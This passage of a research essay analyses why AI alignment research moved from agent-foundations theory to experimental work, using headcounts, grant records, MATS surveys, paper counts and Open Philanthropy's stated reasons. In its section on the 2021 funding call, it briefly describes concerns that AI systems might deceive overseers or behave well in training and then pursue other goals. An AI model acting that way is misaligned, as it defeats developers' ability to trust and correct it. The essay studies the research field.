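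Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants compiled from public sources, makes some of these comparisons easier, but it can't include grants that funders keep private. Grant databases also omit what AI companies spend on their own research. If Shah's rough comparison of Google's spending with Open Philanthropy's is right, even a complete record of philanthropic grants could miss more than half of the money for empirical work.

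## Researcher numbers since 2017 and the effect of counting company teams

Grant records miss most of the people at AI companies, but a headcount can include them. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists organizations doing technical AI safety research and gives a rough estimate of full-time-equivalent staff for each. For the big companies, McAleese based his estimates partly on research agendas and counted only teams that work full-time on safety or interpretability. This leaves out employees who sometimes work on safety, and he acknowledged there could be many of them. Technical AI safety is also broader than alignment research, since it includes groups that work on AI security or forecasting.

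The published total is 629 FTE at 70 organizations in the text but 645 in the last line of the table. The table's 69 rows add up to 629. McAleese had agreed to remove a duplicate entry that a reader spotted, so 645 is probably left over from an earlier version. He treats three of the groups as having closed in 2024: MIRI's technical research, FHI, and Bowman's group at New York University. Removing their 25 FTE leaves 604, his figure for 2025. Using 645 instead of 629 would change the shares below by at most about 0.1 percentage points.

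### How fast the field grew

McAleese had made a similar count in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022). It found 277 full-time technical researchers, which he rounded to 300, with a range from 99 to 558. The total therefore roughly doubled by 2025.

The 2022 and 2025 counts don't cover the same people. In 2022, McAleese included 80 people under "Other", whom he found by checking who had recently posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. They included graduate students, participants in training programmes and independent researchers such as Wentworth. The 2025 list has almost nobody who works alone. The number of researchers at organizations, which excludes the 80, tripled from 197 to about 600. Some of that increase came from a more thorough search. For example, the Stanford Center for AI Safety opened in 2018 and has 20 FTE in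 the 2025 list, but is missing from the 2022 list.

The 2025 analysis also has a curve that shows the number of researchers growing by 21% a year since 2010. Shallow Review similarly puts the field's growth at around 20% a year. But the curve can't be used as a history of the field, because McAleese gave each organization its present size in every year since it opened. The curve therefore includes 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind from 2010 onwards, although Farquhar put the number at three or four at the end of 2016. McAleese agreed with a reader who objected that the curve's 2015 figure of about 50 was too high.

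This method gives 110 researchers for 2017. In the 2022 count, McAleese assumed that each organization grew in a straight line from zero, which gives about 40 for the same year. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* cites Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, who put the number at about 30 in 2017. Depending on which figure is right, the field grew between fivefold and twentyfold by 2025, or 24% to 46% a year.

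The curve also makes theory's early share look too small, so it misses much of theory's later decline. It shows 12 FTE in agent foundations in 2017 (ten at MIRI and two at CORAL, a small research group), which is 11% of the total. At MIRI and the three companies with safety researchers in 2016, the share was about 27% to 29%. That range is somewhat too high for the whole field because it leaves out university researchers. But the curve is further off, because it shows 45 FTE at Google DeepMind and OpenAI in 2016, when the two companies had about five.

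### Theory's share with and without company staff

The narrow count covers only agent foundations and puts theory at 8 full-time equivalents (FTE) in 2025. The middle count adds four at the Alignment Research Center and one at the British agency ARIA, for a total of 13. The broad count also adds ten at Timaeus and Simplex, for a total of 23.

Theory's share then depends on which company staff belong in the field. McAleese counts 90 FTE at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, including 5 at Meta. Including post-training staff would add more than 500, by Arb Research's estimate. Mentat attributes to Olson an intermediate count of 373 company safety staff, which also covers xAI. The third row of the table uses 373 in place of McAleese's figures for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and keeps his 5 for Meta.

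| Who counts as a researcher | All FTE | Narrow (8) | Middle (13) | Broad (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody at the four companies | 514 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Everyone in the 2025 list | 604 | 1.3% | 2.2% | 3.8% |
| The list with the 2026 count of company safety staff | 892 | 0.9% | 1.5% | 2.6% |
| The list plus 500 post-training staff | 1,104 | 0.7% | 1.2% | 2.1% |

Including post-training staff roughly halves theory's share, though some of those 500 people may already be among the 90. Leaving out the companies altogether hardly raises theory's share. If company hiring had caused most of the fall, theory would still have a large share among everyone else, as in the invented example where half of the nonprofit researchers were theorists throughout. Theory's actual share outside the four companies is between 1.6% and 4.5%, because most researchers at nonprofits, universities, start-ups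 and government bodies run experiments too. The largest groups outside the four companies are the AI Security Institute with 50 FTE, METR with 31, Apart Research with 30 and Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, with 29.

Company teams also made up a larger share of the field in 2016 than in McAleese's 2025 list. In 2016, DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain had five or six of the 12 to 13 researchers at MIRI and the companies, or 42% to 46%. Including the three AI safety researchers at FHI lowers this to between 33% and 38%, and including university researchers would lower it further. In 2025, the four companies had 15%. Their growth could explain the fall in theory's share only if their own share of the field had grown. It grew only if post-training staff are counted, in which case the companies employ 53% of all researchers.

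New organizations of every kind still produced a composition effect. Organizations that opened in 2018 or later account for 85% of active FTE, or 78% without Anthropic and Meta. Only about 1% of the researchers at these newer organizations work at agent foundations groups. Theory could have lost most of its share simply because so few of the new jobs were in theory.

If MIRI's ten technical FTE had stayed and had all worked on agent foundations, the narrow count would be 18 of 614, or 2.9%, instead of 1.3%. On that assumption, MIRI's retreat cut the number of people with jobs in agent foundations by more than half, but theory's share would have fallen by about nine tenths since 2016 even without it. In absolute terms, the narrow count rose from 3.5 in 2016 to 8 in 2025 if half of MIRI's seven researchers worked on agent foundations in 2016, and barely changed if all seven did.

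### How many theorists the list misses

The narrow count of 8 FTE is probably too low. The 2025 list omits Wentworth, as well as Demski and Garrabrant, who planned to continue their research after leaving MIRI. It also puts each organization in a single category, which may hide theorists in Vincent Conitzer's group, listed as 8 FTE under multi-agent alignment. Conitzer and two colleagues have studied how programs should act when they can simulate one another, a question about idealized agents, but he has also worked on using language models to design rules for settings such as auctions. Counting the whole group as agent foundations would double the narrow count.

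A generous upper estimate that allows for some of these omissions is 61 of 604, or 10%. It starts with the 23 FTE in the broad count and adds everyone at CHAI (10), in Conitzer's group (8), and at PIBBSS and ACS (5 each), two groups that McAleese calls interdisciplinary, plus ten people at the AI Security Institute. Many of those people run experiments, so the true share is probably well below 10%. Even 10% is far below the share that agent foundations alone had at MIRI and the companies in 2016.

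The list may miss many other researchers too. One reader noticed that McAleese's revisions had always raised the numbers for past years, because he kept finding people who had long been in the field. The reader estimated from the size of those revisions that the true total in 2025 might be 50% to 100% higher. The narrow share would fall to between 0.7% and 0.9% if none of the missing people were theorists, but it would rise if many were independent theorists. Theorists are easier to miss than most researchers, since they can work without an employer, a laboratory or a computing budget.

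Arb Research offers a partial check, because it estimates staffing by research programme and not by employer. It gives figures for eight programmes in its theory branch:

| Programme | Estimated FTE |
|---|---|
| Tiling agents (agents that keep their goals when they modify themselves) | 1–10 |
| High-actuation spaces (describing an AI's goals without relying on its hardware or design) | 1–10 |
| Behaviour alignment theory (proofs about how powerful agents will act) | 1–10 |
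| Other work on corrigibility (whether an AI accepts correction) | 1–10 |
| Natural abstractions | 1–10 |
| The learning-theoretic agenda (Kosoy's programme, which includes infra-Bayesianism) | 3 |
| Asymptotic guarantees (proofs that a safety method works if it has enough resources) | 5–10 |
| Heuristic explanations (the Alignment Research Center's work on predicting a network's outputs) | 1–10 |
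| Total | 14–73 |

Asymptotic guarantees and heuristic explanations belong in the middle count. The other six programmes add up to between 8 and 53, so McAleese's 8 FTE for agent foundations matches the bottom of Arb Research's range. The top of the range is implausible because every programme would need to be at its maximum. Some people also appear more than once, such as Wentworth, who is under both natural abstractions and behaviour alignment theory.

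The main entry for agent foundations has no staffing figure. It names eight people, two of whom, Demski and Sam Eisenstat, also appear elsewhere in the theory branch. Adding the other six would raise the low end of the overall range from 14 to 20, if all of them worked full-time.

The middle count is the least certain of the three. Arb Research estimates that guaranteed-safe AI has 10 to 100 FTE, which it counts outside its theory branch, while McAleese's list has only one FTE in that category, at ARIA. Adding all of that work to the theory branch would raise Arb Research's theory total to between 24 and 173 FTE, although some of the work is experimental. Arb Research also estimates 50 to 100 FTE for a single interpretability topic, finding and monitoring the concepts inside a model, which may be more than the whole theory branch has.

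### Counts from 2026

The headcounts from 2026 cover only parts of the field. Olson's column counts 373 people who focus on making AI safe, or 3.4% of the roughly 11,000 employees at the companies it covered. This is consistent with Arb Research's estimate that safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of five AI companies. If the whole field had kept growing at 21% a year, it would have about 730 technical FTE in 2026, but that figure is extrapolated from a curve with the faults described above. AI agents also now do some of the research, and Arb Research notes that its company percentages don't count them.

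### Newcomers or converts

The growth in experimental work must have come mostly from people new to alignment, because there were never enough theorists to supply much of it by switching. MIRI had about nine research staff in mid-2017. If all of them had later switched to experiments, they would make up 1.5% of the researchers in 2025.

Researchers who switched from theory also cannot account for most of the field's more recent growth. In 2022, McAleese counted ten researchers at MIRI, two at the Alignment Research Center and 80 under "Other". Even if everyone under "Other" was a theorist, which is certainly an exaggeration, and all 92 people had switched by 2025, they would equal only 28% of the 327 researchers the field added. Switching could still explain a good part of theory's own losses, since a few departures greatly shrink a group of ten or twenty.

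The training programme MATS has collected the most useful evidence about where researchers came from. It asked the 63 participants in its winter 2023–24 programme what they would most likely have been doing without it. The most common answer was independent alignment research, which 24% expected to do without a mentor and another 13% with one. A further 21% would have been working at a technology company on something other than alignment, and 13% would have been taking classes. Over a third therefore expected to do alignment research anyway, but the survey did not ask whether it was theoretical. In the written answers that MATS quotes, participants mention machine-learning engineering, software development, coursework and doctoral research, but none mentions giving up theory.

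Nearly half of the MATS participants were students, and 28% had a doctorate or were working on one. They mostly went into experimental subjects, and 52% of the final presentations covered interpretability. MATS worried about its influence on the field because it was training about 60 people and estimated that there were about 500 technical researchers. It planned to reduce interpretability's share in later programmes.

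In 2024, MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. About half were working or interning on alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. These two groups total about 56 people, equal to 17% of the growth between McAleese's two counts. The comparison is loose because his 2022 count already included some MATS participants and because most former participants did not reply to the survey. Those who had stayed in the field may also have been more likely to reply.

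A few people in the survey moved towards theory rather than away from it. One described working on "prosaic agent foundations" with MIRI's team. Another, who mentioned the Alignment Research Center, thought they would probably have spent some time on agent foundations if they had not joined MATS. These individual answers don't show how common such moves were.

A later survey, MATS (2026), is less useful for tracing careers. Former participants answered it in the third quarter of 2025. Its table lists 94% of one cohort at AI safety organizations and 100% of the same cohort at leading AI companies. The two categories must overlap heavily or contain an error, so the survey can't show how many people the companies hired.

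### Whether newcomers wanted to do theory

New researchers may have avoided theory because they preferred experiments, or because few places were open to theorists. For winter 2024–25, MATS had a track called AI agency, which covered agent foundations, cooperation between AI systems and research on how an AI could learn values. Researchers in that track made up 17% of those who applied to be mentors and 16% of those accepted, so mentor selection did not greatly disadvantage them. They supervised 10 of the 77 participants, or 13%. Agent foundations was only part of the track. Of the 12 advisers who rated prospective mentors, only one worked on agent foundations, while six worked on interpretability.

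MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) reports that completed applications rose from 878 for winter 2024–25 to 2,210 for summer 2026. With so many applicants, the programme's choice of mentors strongly affects what newcomers study.

For summer 2026, applicants could choose several tracks, including one for theory. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) gives the results, after removing a few duplicate applications:

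| | All applicants | Chose empirical | Chose theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 1,683 | 687 |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or team | 189 | 147 | 75 |
| Received an offer | 126 | 107 | 36 |

Almost a third of applicants chose theory, a far larger share than theory has among working researchers. Choosing a track takes little effort, though, and an applicant who chose both may have preferred experiments. Of the 126 people who received offers, 107 had chosen the empirical track and 36 had chosen theory, so at least 17 had chosen both. The table doesn't show which kind of project anyone went on to do.

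Mentors ranked 11% of the theory applicants and 9% of those who chose the empirical track, so they did not seem to find the theory applicants weaker. But only 48% of the ranked theory applicants received an offer, compared with 73% of the ranked empirical applicants. A shortage of places with theory mentors could explain this difference, although the overlap between the tracks makes it hard to be sure. Wentworth's explanation concerns what happens later, when researchers need results to renew their funding, so it can't be tested with these figures. The figures suggest that many newcomers in 2026 were at least willing to consider theory.

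## What came first: the models, the arguments or the money

Most of the growth in experimental work came from newcomers, so the dates of their arrival help to test the five explanations.

### What each explanation predicts

If arguments about tractability caused the shift in researchers and funding, experimental work should have grown in the years after the main texts appeared, even if the available models had barely improved. If usable models caused it, experimental work should have grown little before June 2020, when OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outsiders, and much more soon afterwards. It might also have risen again after the release of ChatGPT and the first Llama models.

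If company hiring caused most of the shift, safety teams at companies should have grown before the rest of the field. If theorists gave up for their own reasons, theory should have shrunk when they lost hope, whatever was happening to empirical work. If the cause was incentives that favour easier problems, theory's share should have declined slowly wherever people depend on short grants, with no sudden change in any particular year.

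Money could be part of several of these explanations. If funders led the change, their grants should predate the organizations they funded.

### The main dates

The earliest text here is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah, Christiano and three others. Many of the later dates come from *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology.

| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Amodei and colleagues list practical safety problems | Argument |
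| November 2016 | Christiano argues that advanced AI may come from today's methods | Argument |
| 2017 | MIRI begins the engineering-heavy projects that replace agent foundations as its priority | Theorists' retreat |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy announces its $30 million grant to OpenAI | Money |
| February 2020 | Open Philanthropy makes its largest award to MIRI, which MIRI announces on 27 April | Money |
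| June 2020 | OpenAI opens GPT-3 to selected outsiders | Model |
| December 2020 | MIRI reports that its main project has largely failed | Theorists' retreat |
| April 2021 | Christiano announces the Alignment Research Center | Organization |
| May 2021 | Anthropic launches | Organization |
| October 2021 | Redwood Research introduces itself | Organization |
| February 2022 | The FTX Future Fund opens | Money |
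| August 2022 | OpenAI publishes its alignment plan | Argument |
| 10 November 2022 | The FTX Future Fund's staff resign | Money |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Model |
| 5 December 2022 | Leike explains why he is optimistic | Argument |
| July 2023 | Meta releases Llama 2, and OpenAI announces its Superalignment team | Model, company hiring |
| September to November 2023 | Belrose and Pope argue that AI is easy to control | Argument |
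| June 2024 | MIRI's agent foundations team leaves | Theorists' retreat |
| Early 2025 | Open Philanthropy invites proposals in 21 technical areas | Money |
| July 2026 | Coefficient Giving announces $160 million for Resolution | Money |

MIRI announced its 2020 award from Open Philanthropy 45 days before GPT-3's API opened, so the award can't show what the funder thought of theory once outsiders could use the model. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) records that the funder's view of the pros and cons of supporting MIRI had changed little.

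MIRI's funding then rose. In May 2021, according to *Timeline of AI safety*, MIRI announced an anonymous donation of $15.6 million in cryptocurrency, about twice the 2020 award, and another worth $4.4 million from Vitalik Buterin. It could spend at most $2.5 million a year of the anonymous donation until 2024. A lack of money can't be why MIRI scaled back its alignment research that same year.

Some of the new organizations also existed before their main grants. Christiano announced the Alignment Research Center in April 2021, and Open Philanthropy made its first grant to it in March 2022. Two people appear to have been working at Redwood since 2019, two years before Open Philanthropy's grants. But Open Philanthropy paid to launch CHAI in 2016. Founders may also start work because they expect a grant, so an organization could exist because of funders even if it started before they funded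 it.

### Organizations and papers by year

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives a founding year for each technical safety organization it lists. Two other sources provide useful counts of safety papers. The compiler of a dataset published in July 2026 searched arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, for a set of safety phrases and counted each matching paper once. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). A language model read their titles and abstracts and classified 2,328 of the papers as AI safety.

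The percentages in the table show the change from the year before.

| Year | Organizations founded | Safety papers on arXiv | Safety papers at the three conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5 | | |
| 2017 | 1 | | |
| 2018 | 2 | | |
| 2019 | 0 | | 9 |
| 2020 | 3 | | 26 (+189%) |
| 2021 | 9 | 351 | 31 (+19%) |
| 2022 | 14 | 427 (+22%) | 48 (+55%) |
| 2023 | 10 | 890 (+108%) | 101 (+110%) |
| 2024 | 15 | 2,191 (+146%) | 370 (+266%) |
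| 2025 | 5 (to September) | 3,813 (+74%) | 744 (+101%) |
| 2026 | | | 999 (before NeurIPS) |

The rise in new organizations began before ChatGPT, with twelve opening in 2020 and 2021. *Timeline of AI safety* gives dates for three of the 14 that opened in 2022, all before ChatGPT: Apart Research had a website by March, Conjecture announced itself in April, and the Center for AI Safety became active around July or August. The dates of the other eleven are harder to find, but ChatGPT appeared with only a month of the year left, so if the 14 openings were spread evenly over the year, about 13 came before it. Anyone who opened an organization that December had probably been planning it for some time.

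Most of the new organizations came after GPT-3, though its influence on some of the best-known ones is uncertain. EleutherAI formed to build an open counterpart to GPT-3. But the founders of Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center worked at OpenAI until around the end of 2020, so they didn't need the API to learn what its models could do. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, returned to theory after leaving OpenAI.

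The number of new organizations changed more than the mix of work they did. Of the eight that opened between 2016 and 2019, only CORAL appears in any of the three counts of theory. Of the 56 that opened from 2020 onwards, the narrow count includes Dovetail Research and Orthogonal, the middle count adds the Alignment Research Center and ARIA, and the broad count adds Timaeus and Simplex. By the broad count, the share doing theory went from one in eight before GPT-3 to about one in nine afterwards. By the narrow count, it fell to one in 28, but one organization is too few to establish the earlier share. The list also classifies groups by their recent work, which may differ from what they did at first. Even so, most new groups were already doing something other than theory before there were capable language models to study.

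The founding years are approximate. The list dates Truthful AI, Owain Evans's group, to 2016, although Evans was still working at FHI in 2017. Two of the three entries for 2020 are university professors, whose groups may not have had a clear starting date. The list also leaves out some early organizations, including Ought and the Median Group, which both launched in 2018. Adding those two and moving Redwood to 2019 would raise the 2017–2019 total from three to six and lower the 2021–2022 total only from 23 to 22, so the rise doesn't depend on these cases.

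McAleese said in the comments on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that the data ended in September, which partly explains the low figure for 2025.

The number of papers grew later than the number of new organizations. In 2022 the number of new organizations rose by 56% and the number of papers on arXiv by 22%. In 2023 fewer organizations opened than the year before, but the number of papers more than doubled. From 2021 to 2025, the number of papers on arXiv grew by an average of 82% a year.

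Some of those papers may have been delayed output from groups that opened in 2021 and 2022, but most probably were not. The number of active organizations on the list grew 2.6-fold, from 25 at the end of 2021 to 66 in 2025, while the number of papers grew nearly elevenfold. The average organization would have had to publish about four times as much to account for the difference.

The conference data suggest that people without ties to the safety field wrote most of the additional safety papers. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a safety organization, training programme or funder on a list that the team had compiled. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text the team could find had such a link. Papers without one account for about 85% of the increase. The team estimates that it missed around 10% of affiliations, too few to change this share much. Machine-learning researchers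 who had never depended on alignment funders or belonged to an alignment group probably wrote many of these papers.

The two paper counts follow a similar pattern, even though one relies on search phrases and the other on a language model's judgement. Both grew fairly slowly in 2022, doubled in 2023 and grew fastest in 2024. A much broader count also supports a change in 2023. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, found about 45,000 articles related to AI safety between 2018 and 2023. The yearly number rose by 312% over that period, or 33% a year on average, with an especially large increase in 2023.

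Some of the growth may come from changes in vocabulary, since a count based on phrases rises when researchers start calling the same work "AI safety". A separate search of the July 2026 dataset found 43 papers on RLHF and related methods in 2022 and 275 in 2023. By then companies were using RLHF to improve their products, so many of those papers may have had little to do with alignment.

Of the 2,328 conference papers, 27 (1.2%) were about agent foundations. This is close to the field's 1.3% share of researchers in 2025, but conference papers are a poor measure of the field because much of its work appears in forum posts and reports. They also underrepresent some experimental subjects. Only nine of the papers were about AI control, the study of how to use AI safely even if it is misaligned.

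### The fall from 67% to 6% of recorded events

The July 2026 dataset also lists 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, such as grants, publications and the opening of new organizations. "Foundations and strategy" made up six of the nine events (67%) in 2005–2013 and 6% of events in 2024–2026, while technical safety rose to about 60%. The drop is weak evidence of a collapse in theory, because reclassifying a single event in the first period would have changed the share by 11 percentage points.

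The later period has 82 events, excluding grants and other funding. If the 6% is a share of those, it represents about five foundations and strategy events in two and a half years, compared with six in the first nine years. These events would then have become more frequent, and their share would have fallen because the compiler recorded many more events of other kinds. However, the compiler searched recent years in much more detail and warns that the counts reflect what was collected, not how much happened.

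The category is also a poor match for theory. It combines agent foundations with forecasting, value learning and research on humanity's long-term prospects, and several of the early events are openings of institutes that study those prospects. It excludes worst-case theory and mathematical theories of neural networks. The dataset is also not independent evidence of the rise in new organizations, since its compiler took many of those organizations from McAleese's list.

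### What the dates rule out

Christiano published his argument early enough that it could have influenced almost everything that followed, but MIRI's share of the field's spending had already fallen sharply by then. Only three organizations on the list opened in the next three years. If the argument alone had been enough, more people should have acted on it before GPT-3. It may have mattered more once a model seemed to support it. EleutherAI held a similar view when it set out to copy GPT-3, and Dario Amodei co-founded Anthropic five years after the 2016 paper.

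Leike published his argument too late for it to explain the organizations that opened in 2020 and 2021, most of those from 2022, or MIRI's decision to scale back. He and his colleagues may have influenced people earlier by making the case in conversation. But *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* relies heavily on experiments that researchers had already run. It cites, for example, a project that trained language models to write better summaries, which Leike calls the first convincing evidence that RLHF worked on such models. For Leike, at least, successful experiments came before the optimism. His argument could have drawn people in from 2023, when OpenAI was recruiting for its Superalignment team.

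Anthropic also did empirical safety work before publishing a full argument for it. It set out its case for an "empirically-driven approach" to safety in March 2023, nearly two years after its launch.

Belrose and Pope's argument can explain even less. The essays on their website date back to February 2023, but 39 of the 69 organizations on McAleese's list had opened by the end of 2022. It might have influenced some of the 30 that opened later, or some of the people who wrote papers in 2024 and 2025. MIRI's leaders had become more pessimistic about alignment, so the argument doesn't fit MIRI's decision to part with its agent foundations team in 2024.

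The order of events best fits the explanation that usable models drove the shift. New organizations multiplied after GPT-3, and papers multiplied after ChatGPT and Llama, with most of the growth in papers coming from people outside the established field. But the arrival of usable models can't explain why MIRI gave agent foundations a lower priority in 2017, or why most new groups before 2020 were not theoretical.

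Some founders of the new organizations of 2021 and 2022 may have been responding to cryptocurrency money rather than to GPT-3. *Timeline of AI safety* reports that Jaan Tallinn's grants rose to between $15 million and $20 million in 2021, largely because the price of Ethereum had gone up. The FTX Future Fund also planned to give away at least $100 million in 2022. The fund's staff resigned 20 days before ChatGPT appeared, so yearly figures can't separate the effects of the two events. The loss of FTX's money might explain why fewer organizations opened in 2023. It is less relevant to the growth in papers, since most of their authors had no known link to the field's funders.

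The dates give less support to company hiring as the first cause. DeepMind and OpenAI had small safety teams by 2016, but the only published growth rates, from Google DeepMind, are for 2023 and 2024, after the rise in new organizations. Anthropic was part of that rise, and the other companies may have been hiring quickly too. Without yearly headcounts from before 2023, nobody can tell whether the companies' safety teams grew before or after the rest of the field.

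MIRI's retreat began before GPT-3, so it can be explained without language models. Explanations based on incentives are harder to test because they don't predict when the shift would happen. A steady incentive to work on easier problems can't by itself explain why the field gained three organizations in three years and then 23 in two.

Timing alone wouldn't prove that one event caused another, because progress in machine learning could have caused several of them. That progress produced GPT-3, made Christiano's premise more believable and gave companies a reason to hire. Advances such as AlphaGo were already changing minds at MIRI before language models became useful.

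## The reasons funders gave: MIRI and the Alignment Research Center

Dates can't show why a funder preferred one kind of research to another, but Open Philanthropy explained several of its funding decisions in writing. If arguments about tractability influenced those decisions, they should appear among the reasons it gave.

### The 2016 review of MIRI

Few people outside MIRI had the background to judge its research, so Open Philanthropy organized an unusually thorough review before deciding on its 2016 grant. MIRI submitted five of its best results from the previous 18 months, all in agent foundations. Four were about logical uncertainty, including logical induction, which MIRI had not yet published. The fifth was about how a computer system can reason reliably about computations like its own. At Open Philanthropy's request, MIRI favoured work by newer staff, to help show what further hires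 might achieve.

Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei took part as technical advisers. Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. None of these eight reviewed logical induction, because MIRI had asked for confidentiality. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a program officer at Open Philanthropy, attended a presentation on it and wrote reviews. Dewey also spent about 100 hours studying MIRI's agenda, mainly to judge whether it would help make advanced AI safer.

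The reviewers found the work as a whole "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". An exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which its reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy thought the five results together amounted to one to three years' work by an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor.

The advisers generally didn't think solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for reducing the risks of AI. Some thought solutions would help but be hard to find. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years, by 2036. Open Philanthropy described its own view of the agenda's relevance as particularly tentative.

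This consensus resembles Christiano's argument that researchers should prepare for advanced AI built with known methods. He published that argument after the review, but as an adviser he could have made it in person. Yet he tended to be the adviser most optimistic about MIRI's work. The advisers doubted that agent foundations would apply to deep learning, but this does not mean they thought deep learning would be easy to align. Open Philanthropy counted MIRI's pessimism in its favour, because it wanted some researchers to focus on how standard approaches could fail.

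Amodei, Olah and Christiano had also co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which proposed a different set of problems from MIRI's. A panel with other members might have judged MIRI more favorably.

MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. If that is right, the reviews are weak evidence about the quality of the research. For example, if reviewers were unimpressed by poor research 90% of the time and by good but unfamiliar research 80% of the time, their being unimpressed would raise the probability that the research was poor from 50% to only 53%. Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative for measuring progress except long conversations with MIRI and other researchers.

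Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to add four to six full-time researchers to a team of seven, but gave $500,000 instead. Several of its reasons for giving anything had little to do with the results under review. It thought the review might be wrong, wanted more people in the field, and credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem early and in detail. It also wanted to compensate MIRI's staff for the time they had spent on the review.

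Open Philanthropy already preferred machine learning. It complained that almost nobody at MIRI had practical experience in the field, and its intuition was that safety research works best when closely tied to the most advanced systems. It held this view four years before GPT-3, so language models can't have been the original reason for it.

### Why support for MIRI grew

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy raised its support for MIRI to $1.25 million a year, largely because of one review. A machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety had been very positive about logical induction. Nobody with comparable credentials had previously shown Open Philanthropy as much enthusiasm for MIRI's technical work. Its own advisers were still sceptical on balance, but it now saw a much stronger case that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable,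 given how different it was from everything else in the field. It had also made more AI grants by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement.

An expert's praise for a theorem therefore brought MIRI funding almost a year after Christiano published his case for prosaic alignment. But by then MIRI was turning to its engineering-heavy projects.

A committee decided how much Open Philanthropy would give MIRI in 2019 and 2020. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, staff and outside advisers read materials from several grantees, discussed them, and each proposed a way to divide a fixed budget. Open Philanthropy then averaged the proposals, so one member's large proposal could raise a grant above the amount most members wanted.

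Open Philanthropy adopted this method because it had trouble deciding how much to give each grantee. It admitted that it provided less oversight and vetting than it would have liked, and warned that other donors sometimes overestimated how deep its investigations went.

In 2016 Open Philanthropy expected to stop supporting MIRI within two or three years unless it saw a stronger case for the research. When explaining its 2019 award, it wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and it gave the same explanation in 2020. Its annual support had roughly tripled since 2017, but neither explanation suggests that it had become more confident in agent foundations.

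Donations to MIRI have since come to show even less about what donors think of theory. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Good Ventures. That is more than any award Open Philanthropy made to MIRI, but by then MIRI was working mainly on communications and policy.

### The 2021 call for work on deep learning

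On 28 October 2021 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for alignment projects that used deep learning. Asya Bergal and Nick Beckstead published the call, *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (2021), with separate descriptions of its four research directions. Steinhardt, one of the advisers from 2016, helped write the description of research on measuring risks. The other directions were interpretability, better ways to use human feedback, and making models truthful and honest. Applicants could ask for up to $1 million over two years.

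Open Philanthropy said the call was about "scenarios where advanced AI systems are built out of large neural networks". A theorem about an idealized agent would not have fit any of the four directions. Open Philanthropy also offered to pay for applicants to fine-tune OpenAI's larger models, and mentioned GPT-2 and EleutherAI's GPT-J as publicly available models. Outsiders could not have done much of this research two years earlier.

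Bergal and Beckstead explained their call by saying that it might be technically hard to build powerful systems whose aims people could trust. They worried that people might be unable to judge a system's more complex actions, or that the system might deceive them. It might also behave well in training so that developers would release it, then pursue different goals. Worst-case theory tries to guard against the same dangers. Belrose and Pope later argued that training hardly ever produces such systems. Anyone they persuaded would have had less reason to issue the call.

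Beckstead had also led the investigations behind the 2016 and 2017 grants to MIRI. He had doubts about agent foundations from the start but recommended funding MIRI anyway, so his record doesn't look like a switch from favoring theory to favoring experiments.

Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) puts the awards at $16.6 million. Open Philanthropy's figure is $15.7 million, and its list omits at least one interpretability researcher whom Good Ventures includes. By either figure, the awards from this one call for proposals exceeded what MIRI had received from Open Philanthropy in five years. The recipients included Surya Ganguli at Stanford, Roger Grosse at Toronto and Sam Bowman at New York University. Much of the money therefore went to established machine-learning researchers rather than to people already working on agent foundations.

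### A shortage of people to evaluate grants

Open Philanthropy's staff have also explained its funding choices by saying that hardly anyone there had time to evaluate technical proposals. Dewey had left his post by the time Open Philanthropy (2022) gave him $175,000 for his own projects. Ajeya Cotra began making technical grants in November 2022. In a 2023 comment on *There should be more AI safety orgs*, a forum post by the founder of a new safety group, she wrote that she was the only person at Open Philanthropy who focused mainly on funding technical research.

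Cotra spent her first few months on applicants who had lost money when FTX collapsed. She then spent much of her time renewing existing grants and considering projects that advisers had referred to her. She chose not to issue an open call because she couldn't have kept up with the applications. She set a higher bar for new organizations than for individuals, since grants to inexperienced founders often led to complications.

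In the same discussion, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund guessed that Open Philanthropy was short of strategic vision as well as grantmakers. The manager wasn't sure that the organization was trying very hard to hire, and noted that people who could have done the job, such as Karnofsky, had moved to other projects.

Peter Favaloro, who also made technical grants at Open Philanthropy, later agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had limited its funding. But when he and his colleagues looked for what they were missing, they were surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund. He was setting up a new team and planned an open call. Open Philanthropy then issued its 2025 call, whose subjects included attacks on models and experiments on models that pretend to be aligned.

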